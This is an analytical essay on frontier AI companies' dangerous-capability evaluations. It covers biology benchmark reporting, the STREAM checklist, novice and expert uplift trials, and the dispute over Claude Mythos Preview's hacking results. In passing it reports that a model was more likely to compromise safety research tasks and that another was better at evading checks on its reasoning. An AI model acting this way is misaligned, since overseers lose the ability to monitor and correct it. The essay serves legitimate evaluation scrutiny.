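One example is OpenAI's report on o3, a model it released in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to make known biological threats, which would have put them over its High threshold. It supported this with four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. It said scores on one were nearing the maximum, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. These results don't rule out that o3 had the dangerous capability, and a reader would naturally take them as evidence that it did. A model may be able to beat experts on written questions and still be little use to a novice in a laboratory, but OpenAI didn't make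 that argument or say what results would have changed its conclusion.

The other example concerns elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6. METR had already scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51 on the same tasks. The gap between the two testers was ten times the gap between the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but didn't explain why. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, though he says there might be a good reason. Google DeepMind is a clearer example because only the scoring changed. It first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then counted several attempts instead of one and got about 0.72.

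Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked his examples of weak elicitation because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. A handful of chosen examples can't establish his conclusion that models' true capabilities are in general substantially higher than reported, but they do show that readers of the reports couldn't have known which scores were too low.

### What eight companies disclosed about biology

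A few days later, Ho and Berg (2025) published a more systematic count in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Ho is a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI. The two reviewed the latest reports of eight companies and defined a benchmark as a set of automatically graded closed questions.

| Company | Biology tests reported for its latest model | Share that were benchmarks |
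|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | about 40% |
| OpenAI | 4 | about 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | about 80% |
| Meta | mentioned tests, gave almost no detail | unknown |
| xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek | none found | – |

Outsiders can interpret benchmarks more easily than other tests because their creators usually publish a method and some sample questions. Ho and Berg considered a low score good evidence that a model adds little risk, but they found high scores hard to interpret, and by 2025 the leading models had high scores on nearly all the public benchmarks. Companies described most of their other tests in so little detail that Ho and Berg could do little to check the results. They also doubted that any of the tests measured hands-on laboratory skill.

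Ho and Berg's best example is a threshold that Anthropic set for Claude Opus 4. In a trial, people planned how to acquire a bioweapon, and those who had only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic would have seen "significant additional risk" if the model multiplied that score by five, to 125%. If the maximum was 100%, even a perfect plan would have multiplied the score by only four, so no model could have crossed the threshold. Perhaps the scale went above 100%, but Anthropic published neither the range of possible scores nor the marking scheme. It also gave a "raw uplift" threshold of 0.8, which Ho and Berg guess is the gain divided by the assisted score. The guess fits, since (125 − 25) / 125 = 0.8, so this was probably the same threshold written another way, with the same problem.

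The threshold made no difference for Opus 4, because Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, a decision Ho and Berg think was largely right. The fault in the threshold is more troubling for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without those safeguards because the model "remained below the thresholds of concern". But Ho and Berg could find this fault only because Anthropic had published a threshold. None of the other seven companies gave a clear one for any individual test.

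Disclosure was just as uneven outside biology. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares companies on several kinds of risk, records everything from a 30-page assessment of misalignment to no tests.

### Details that could help an attacker

Companies can reasonably defend some of these gaps, because an attacker could learn from a full account of a biology test which steps of making a weapon a model is good at, and how to get the best out of it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, sorts information into three tiers in its *Issue Brief*: for the public, for trusted networks such as government agencies and other developers, and for those directly responsible for the model's safety. It puts exact threat models and in-depth methods in the second tier, and specific weaknesses that an attacker could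 exploit in the third.

Ho and Berg accept part of this defence, but reply that companies also leave out a good deal of information that no attacker could use, such as the range of possible scores on a test, whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's ability, and who did the red teaming. OpenAI, for example, described red teaming of o3's biological safeguards without saying whether the red-teamers were experts.

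The list from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, mostly supports Ho and Berg. The Forum wants companies to publish the expertise of participants, the scores of the humans used for comparison, the limitations of each study, and a sample question with any hazardous part removed. It puts the details of elicitation in the middle tier but records that many experts wanted them public, and it suggests that companies could at least publish how many hours they spent on elicitation. It also reports an argument that companies should be more open when they claim that a model *lacks* a capability, because outsiders need to examine that claim and the results should contain less that an attacker could use.

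### A reporting standard, and how three reports scored

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned such requests into a checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and non-profit groups. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- what danger the test is relevant to, which scores would show that the capability is present or absent, and a sample question
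- how many questions there are, who wrote them, and how people or programs graded the answers
- which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, and how they elicited its abilities
- the scores, with their uncertainty and the number of runs
- how humans did on the same test, or why no human comparison was possible
- what the developer concludes, what evidence would have led to a different conclusion, and how long staff had to study the results before release

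Each criterion earns one point, half a point or nothing. A developer that considers a detail too sensitive to publish can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead. Anthropic has done something similar for its claims about AI research by giving METR a confidential document, which METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on in part.

In one of the sample answers McCaslin and colleagues wrote for STREAM, their reporting standard, an imaginary developer registers in advance how it will interpret a test score. A score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert troubleshooting ability. A score above 60% would be only minor evidence that the model has it, and would lead to more testing. This explanation takes only a few sentences, but Stein-Perlman found none like it in OpenAI's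 report on o3. A developer could still get full marks on STREAM with a bad test or a dangerous model, since the standard covers only the reporting.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least in part for one benchmark, and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and Google at most 5 of 19. In the overall comparison, 16 of the 23 criteria were each met by at least one company, so the companies could fix much of the problem by copying each other's reporting practices. No company met the other seven. No report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of what results would have overturned its conclusion.

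The omissions could mislead a careful reader. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio's recommended format, which it published only after OpenAI's report, requires the model to pick every correct answer, and there o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier format had apparently hidden a real improvement. Google, for its part, compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the rest. (On the virology test, the experts had taken the harder format, which flatters the model.)

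All three people who did this scoring had also helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score some items differently. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finishing. Their scores cover only three reports from one spring, and they had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

### What changed in 2026

The companies partly avoided the criticism of their biology claims by changing the claims. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a follow-up from the summer of 2025, Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now all said that their best models might have dangerous biological abilities, and that safeguards made them safe to release. OpenAI no longer has to explain why its latest model falls short of High in biology, because its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats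 all three models in the family as High, including the cheapest.

This made evidence about safeguards more important. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their filters worked, though not a complete argument. Google had published almost none. xAI said its model refused nearly all harmful requests, but he found that it did not refuse direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin.

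Anthropic still claims that its models lack capabilities at the higher CB-2 level, and it explains why much better than OpenAI did for o3. In passages thezvi quotes from the report on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic says the model is very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but cites papers with only shallow relevance and overrates the novelty of small variations on existing work. Those are reasons why the model might not replace a rare expert, and another expert could dispute them. But Anthropic hasn't said what result would have changed its mind. thezvi agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but he calls such marginal judgements "a function of vibes" and still wants to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

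Anthropic is more specific about AI research. For Opus 5.5, it said that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. A specific figure gives readers something to dispute. When Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.2, thezvi objected that METR had just estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times inside the company, for a somewhat different model. Readers who compare reports over time also have to check whether the threshold has changed, since Anthropic updated its thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons in its August 2026 *Risk Report*.

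Developers' reports support their conclusions less well on elicitation. OpenAI says in *GPT-5.6 August Updates* that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". Testing at the highest setting is sensible, but in its o3 report, which Reed and colleagues quote, OpenAI had called evaluations a lower bound on what a model might do. If METR got better results from Sonnet 3.6 because it used a better scaffold, maximum reasoning effort would not have closed the gap.

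Outsiders still can't check many of the figures. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared Anthropic's report with four of its earlier ones and with reports from OpenAI and Google. It found that several of Anthropic's best scores depended on internal software, private methods, large budgets or settings that the public can't use, and that the other companies had similar problems. Simula also objected to the presentation. Anthropic published AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, but put it under a reassuring headline. Someone who reads only the executive summary may therefore get a more positive impression than the full report supports.

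### Commercial motives

A company that reports a dangerous capability usually has to pay for safeguards, and these inconvenience customers. Anthropic admits that its filters on Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests. Ho and Berg point out that companies therefore have an incentive to test or report too little, and they suggest trusting outside testers more. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a Future of Life Institute report that found the largest developers had weakened key commitments as their models became more powerful. This is some evidence that companies want to escape costly promises, but it doesn't show that anyone distorted a test result.

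Other critics see the opposite incentive. Daily Sabah reported in June 2026 that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that would push its competitors aside. Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, said that OpenAI's and Anthropic's talk of a possible slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". Both companies had just filed preliminary papers to go public, and Anthropic's sale followed in November, according to thezvi's *AI #195*. Marcus was talking about proposals to slow down, though, not any capability test results.

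Danger can help sell a product. Anthropic restricted direct access to Mythos 5.1 because of what it could do in biology and hacking, but used the model's capabilities to power a security product for business customers. Yet much of what companies publish would make poor advertising. OpenAI reported, as thezvi notes, that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading checks on its reasoning in some tests. And when OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that a model had reached its Critical threshold for hacking, it committed itself to stronger safeguards during development and before release.

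People who reject the marketing theory also point out that the warnings began before the companies existed. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, years before he co-founded Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, give similar warnings and don't work for a major AI company. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to warn about the technology, and probably gave up millions of dollars in shares.

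This is good evidence that the fear is sincere. It gives much less support to a claim about a particular model, because someone who has expected dangerous AI since 2015 may be too quick to interpret an ambiguous test score as a sign of danger.

A motive to exaggerate makes a company's claims weaker evidence. Suppose a company would announce a dangerous capability 90% of the time when its model has one, and 10% of the time when it doesn't. An announcement then multiplies the odds that the capability is real by nine. If the hope of publicity raises that 10% to 60%, an announcement multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which makes it weak evidence for the capability. It would be evidence against the capability only if the company were more likely to make the announcement when its model lacked the capability than when its model had it, and neither Sacks nor Marcus has argued that.

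Suspicion of a developer's motives also doesn't settle much by itself, because a critic can find a motive for any conclusion, whatever the tests found. In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said that the model had CB-1 capabilities but lacked CB-2 capabilities. A critic could attribute the first statement to marketing and the second to saving money.

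## What happened when claims about biology were tested on people?

In early 2025, AI models began to outscore biologists on written biology tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists who took SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, even though the virologists answered questions in their own specialities. The virologists averaged 22.1% on the test, which gave a mark only for picking exactly the right set of answers. A virologist who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time would get the whole question right only 22% of the time. Models have since widened their lead, and in April 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview.

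In May 2025, Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give novices significant help with biological weapons. It released the model with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) mentions Anthropic's trials of bioweapon planning as a factor in that decision. It also notes that earlier uplift studies were extremely small, some with 8 to 10 participants.

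### The objection about hands-on skill

Written tests and planning exercises involve no hands-on laboratory work. Much of that work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and by watching others, and can't easily put into words. Examples include keeping a sample free of contamination and telling by eye whether cells are healthy. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) compares a written protocol to a good recipe book, which doesn't turn its owner into a top chef. A would-be attacker also needs a laboratory, equipment and materials, which a chatbot can't supply.

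How much a model helps also depends on who is using it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language. A virologist who gets a partly wrong answer may notice the mistake and know what to ask next, but a novice may do neither. A model's score on such questions is therefore better evidence of its usefulness to experts than of its usefulness to novices.

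Early tests on people were inconclusive. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a red-team study in which participants planned a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. The main comparison involved 36 people, excluding a few extra teams with other skills. Scores were slightly lower with one of the two models than with the internet alone and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI's 100-participant trial that year also found gains too small to be statistically significant. Both studies used models that are long out of date. Refusals also hindered RAND's participants, so its result is weak evidence about how much a model of that time could have helped someone who got past them.

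In an early hands-on pilot, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a routine genetic-engineering task in harmless bacteria. Some could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the others only the internet. The people with o1 did somewhat better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With only five people in each group, it wouldn't have been significant even if everyone in one group had succeeded and only two in the other had.

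### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran a far larger trial in the summer of 2025, through a research group called Active Site. They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters on biological content switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Most participants were undergraduates, and about four in five studied science or engineering, so they were fairly close to the people with "basic technical backgrounds" described in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold.

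Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus that doesn't cause disease, and measuring an amount of RNA. Together, the tasks model the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked but couldn't ask another person for help. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

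AI developers helped pay for the trial through the Frontier Model Forum, which had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

The trial's preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 people without them (6.6%). That gives an uplift ratio U of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On this outcome alone, the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

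The results for individual tasks are a little more informative:

| Task | Success rate with models ÷ success rate with internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. In cell culture, which came closest, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed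 fewer attempts. This is the trial's best evidence that the models helped with a particular task. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks, in two versions of the sample, without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one result this strong could be due to chance.

Few people finished the harder tasks, so each result on its own is very imprecise. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimate that access to models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true figure is above 1. An analysis chosen after a trial deserves less weight than one registered beforehand, though three alternative versions gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

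People with models also got further before they gave up or ran out of time. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives 16 out of 17, presumably because it divides the tasks differently.) The 21 steps are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries through to the later counts. In a separate analysis of how far each person got, the probability that models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

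In molecular cloning, participants with models made their first request for materials sooner than the others, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

### What the null result rules out

The trial does rule out the success rates many people had expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks, against 18.8% of the group with only the internet. In a companion study, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 27% and 12%. Only 4 of the 77 novices with models succeeded, so the true rate for novices using these models is probably between 2% and 13%, well below either forecast. The forecasters also overestimated the internet-only group, so part of their error was underestimating how hard the tasks were.

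The trial could easily have missed a more modest effect. Given how few people finished, Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance if models tripled them. A null result was therefore 64% likely if models doubled the odds, and at least 95% likely if they made no difference. Getting a null result lowers the odds of a doubling, relative to no effect, by only about a third, and those of a tripling by about 70%. A trial with a good chance of detecting a doubling would need many more people.

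More skilful users might also get more from the same models. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use a language model before the trial. The group with models then sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture than people who used them less, so more of the same kind of use probably wouldn't have helped.

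The results only partly support the tacit-knowledge objection. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which makes sense if novices need to watch somebody do the work. But cell culture was expected to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, and more than half of the participants with only the internet managed it. Molecular cloning went much worse, because participants needed a model to analyse DNA sequences and recommend materials, and the models often got both wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND, later reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. They concluded that tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier.

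This makes the trial less reassuring about newer models. A better model can stop giving wrong advice, even though it can't give its user practice at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the 2026 models give more accurate advice than the mid-2025 ones. Some novices using the newer models may still fail at a later step, and only another trial on people could show whether they do. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, partly because benchmarks built from the tidy images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of real laboratory work. That should make the scores more realistic, but the models are still tested without a novice.

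Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because they didn't test specialised biology models or models connected to automated laboratory equipment. But they also supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. A 5% completion rate in this trial therefore overstates a novice's chance of making a virus from scratch, with or without a model.

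Claude Opus 4 was one of the models available to participants, so the trial is also a partial check on Anthropic's decision of May 2025. Together, all Claude models produced about a quarter of the text that participants generated. Anthropic had claimed only that it could not rule out significant help, and the trial's interval extends to 2.62, so significant help still can't be ruled out. The precaution was reasonable given the evidence Anthropic had nine months before these results came out. However, Opus 4 probably could not coach a typical novice through the laboratory work.

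A large uplift in a trial wouldn't necessarily mean an equally large increase in risk. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's estimates.

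### Large gains on computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues published a study in the same month as Hong and colleagues and found a much larger effect. They gave novices eight sets of computer-based (*in silico*) biology tasks. Six sets were difficult questions, and the other two involved programming or design. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

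Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure appears to be an odds ratio, which slightly exaggerates the difference. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the ratio of accuracies, U, was roughly 3.5.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, the latter above the experts' average. On another SecureBio test, about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with models, while experts scored 31.0%. Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four tests, and experts outscored novices with models on only one, a molecular biology test, by 32.5% to 25.3%.

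Yet the novices often did worse than the models did alone. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice what novices scored with their help. On LAB-Bench, another set of questions, the models alone scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%. About 83% of participants tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Some presumably rejected correct answers. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

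The one clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think working back and forth with a model is more useful on open-ended problems. But the comparison isn't clean, because a few participants had found the questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for that test early as a result.

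Models gave no advantage on a long virology design task, where novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. All participants received the key research paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made the task a test of reading rather than of finding information. If so, much of the models' benefit on other tasks may have come from helping novices find the right information quickly. The result is shaky, however, because the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions.

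The study also had few participants. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered all the written questions, alternating between working with and without models, and another 47 with programming experience typically did one coding or design task each. Some had tested language models before. Ten people are too few to show how much the effect varies across the public, even if they answer many questions. The uplift is still unlikely to be a fluke, because it was large and appeared on seven of the eight sets of tasks.

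Zhang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about safeguards than their evidence supports. They infer that safeguards hardly hinder misuse because 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. But the participants were answering benchmark questions, and many such questions look like ordinary science. Someone who asked a model for direct help with a weapon might have had more difficulty.

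### Why the two studies differ

Both studies used much the same models, so the models can't explain the difference. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because Hong and colleagues' interval for a typical task ends at 2.62 and Zhang and colleagues' begins at 2.63, though one is for a ratio of success rates and the other for a ratio of odds.

The difference between the tasks explains more. When the task is to answer a question, a model can do all of it and the novice only has to pass the answer on, but in a laboratory the novice still has to carry out the experiment. Mistakes also matter more in a procedure, where every step has to be right. A model that is right 80% of the time scores 80% on a test of separate questions, but it gets all the steps of a five-step procedure right only 33% of the time. Hong and colleagues' participants could try again after a failure, but some attempts took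 days, and a novice often couldn't tell which step had gone wrong.

People without models also did better in the laboratory than on the hard questions. They had eight weeks and could watch videos of the techniques. Because 55% of them succeeded at cell culture with only the internet, U couldn't exceed 1.8 for that task even if everyone with a model succeeded. U could be much larger on Zhang and colleagues' tasks, where people without models scored around 5%. But high success without models can't explain the results for molecular cloning and virus production, because few people succeeded at those with or without a model.

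Knowledge of biology doesn't explain the gap either. Half of Hong and colleagues' participants studied a biological subject, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave their written tests to people with backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science. Models may help people more when they know less about the subject to begin with, at least when the task is to answer questions.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. How worrying that is depends on which part of the work would stop an attacker. If hands-on skill is the main obstacle, the results from Hong and colleagues are reassuring, at least for models of that generation. The results from Zhang and colleagues matter more if attackers fail earlier, because they can't find the right information or design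 a workable plan. The distinction may also matter less over time. The review reports that AI agents already beat the median expert on some laboratory-automation tasks, and if machines do the physical work, a person's lack of practice is less of an obstacle.

### Trials with trained biologists

Anthropic has since run trials on people with more training. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes two exercises for biologists with doctorates but no background in biological weapons or defence. The exercises used a version of the model without the usual safety training.

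In one exercise, participants had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus that is difficult to make, but for which scientists had already published a method. Graders scored each protocol out of 96 points and checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the 6 who had only the internet. The two groups reportedly averaged 64% and 37% of the available points, so the ratio of their scores, U, was about 1.7.

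The uplift disappears when it is measured by whether the protocols would work. Nobody produced a complete protocol. People with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical failures on average, and even the best protocol contained two. A single critical failure is enough to stop a protocol from working, so a biologist who goes from seven to four has a better document but still no working method. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would consider an average below 1.8 notable, and the result was far above that.

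A skilled reader might still find and repair two errors, particularly if failed experiments revealed where they were. Partial success is therefore more useful to a patient team with some expertise than to a lone novice, which is some reason to track the average number of failures even while every protocol fails.

That average is hard to track with such small groups. Ten people with Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6 critical failures on average, more than the 5.6 made by ten people with the older Opus 4.5. This may be partly because the Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the Opus 4.6 group had three. But if luck or a change in the timetable can make results look worse by one failure, the improvement of 1.3 between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview isn't strong evidence of progress by itself. Mythos Preview also averaged 4.0 failures when it worked alone with extra tools, slightly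 fewer than biologists made with its help. Zhang and colleagues had seen much the same with novices, so the biologists' doctorates apparently didn't change the result.

In the other exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. All ten had the model, so expert graders judged the uplift without a comparison group working unaided. Anthropic would have considered even one credible plan that the model had substantially improved notable, but the graders found none. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it, and they rated the results as similar to those for earlier models. Experts, by contrast, could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, so the model hadn't made up for the expertise these participants lacked. Graders of the later exercise with Mythos 5.2 also rated every plan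 low on feasibility.

People with some training may gain more from models than complete novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that they can ask more precise questions and are better at judging the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with more experience of biology benefited more in cell culture, but they had recruited only people with very little experience, so they were very unlikely to detect such an effect. Anthropic's protocol trial can't settle the question either, because it measured only written work. As Anthropic acknowledges, a biologist with a perfect protocol would still have considerable difficulty carrying it out in the laboratory, where this kind of virus is hard even for experts to work with.

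## Were the claims about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability overstated?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public, largely because it was so good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, access to the model so they could fix their own software first. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman called the decision a "terrifying warning sign". Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* (2026), replied that there was no evidence yet that Mythos had significantly changed the danger.

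Claims about hacking are usually easier to check than claims about biology, but this dispute dragged on, partly because people did not distinguish finding a vulnerability from developing an exploit. Developing an exploit means building something that uses the vulnerability, for example to take over the computer. An attacker needs both abilities, and a model can be much better at one than the other.

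### What Anthropic claimed

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave Mythos a prompt of about a paragraph, asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model could read the code, run the program to test for flaws, and write a report. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files Mythos had ranked most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then filtered out trivial reports, and human contractors checked the most serious ones before Anthropic contacted the software's maintainers.

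The model can't have memorised these flaws, because nobody knew about them. The best-known one had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

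The results on exploits were more striking. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla then fixed. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write working exploits for them, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times. Since Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws, this test compares only the ability to exploit them. In a broader test with roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source software, Opus 4.6 reached the third of five severity levels once and never went higher. Mythos reached the fifth level, full control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

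The Firefox figure counts successful attempts, many of them presumably on the same flaws. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Lie, 2026) instead describes it as 181 usable attacks built from flaws that Mythos itself had found. Newport cites a critic, Philo Groves, who noted that the attack needed some common security features to be off. The test therefore shows a big difference between two models, but not that Mythos could have taken over an ordinary Firefox user's computer.

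Outsiders couldn't check most of the other claims, because over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic wouldn't describe a flaw until maintainers had fixed it. Instead, it published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its evidence. Once Anthropic releases the documents, anyone can use the fingerprints to confirm that the documents existed in April, but not that they are correct.

Schneier, a well-known security expert, and Lie complained that the public had seen "a highlight reel" and didn't know how often Mythos raised false alarms. Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, and came within one level in 98%. But the contractors saw only reports that had already passed Anthropic's filtering, so these figures don't show how many bad reports Mythos produced before that. Anthropic concentrated on errors in how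 a program uses memory, which an automatic tool can confirm, so the complaint matters less for those than for mistakes in a program's logic, where a person often has to decide whether the behaviour is a flaw.

Carlini and colleagues also said that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. This is an anecdote, and people who work at Anthropic are probably much better at using its models than most amateurs.

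### Could small models find the same flaws?

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, soon published the objection that sceptics cited most. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, gave much smaller and cheaper models code containing the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, all eight models, including one that cost only 11 cents per million tokens, recognised a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. Only one of the eight fully recovered the harder OpenBSD flaw.

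These models had a much easier task than Mythos. AISLE gave them the function (a short, self-contained piece of code) that contained the flaw, often with a hint about what to consider. AISLE was open about this. A reader of Newport's article quotes AISLE's statement that the results are "an upper bound" on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. AISLE also asked the models only to explain how an attacker might exploit the flaw, not to build and test an exploit.

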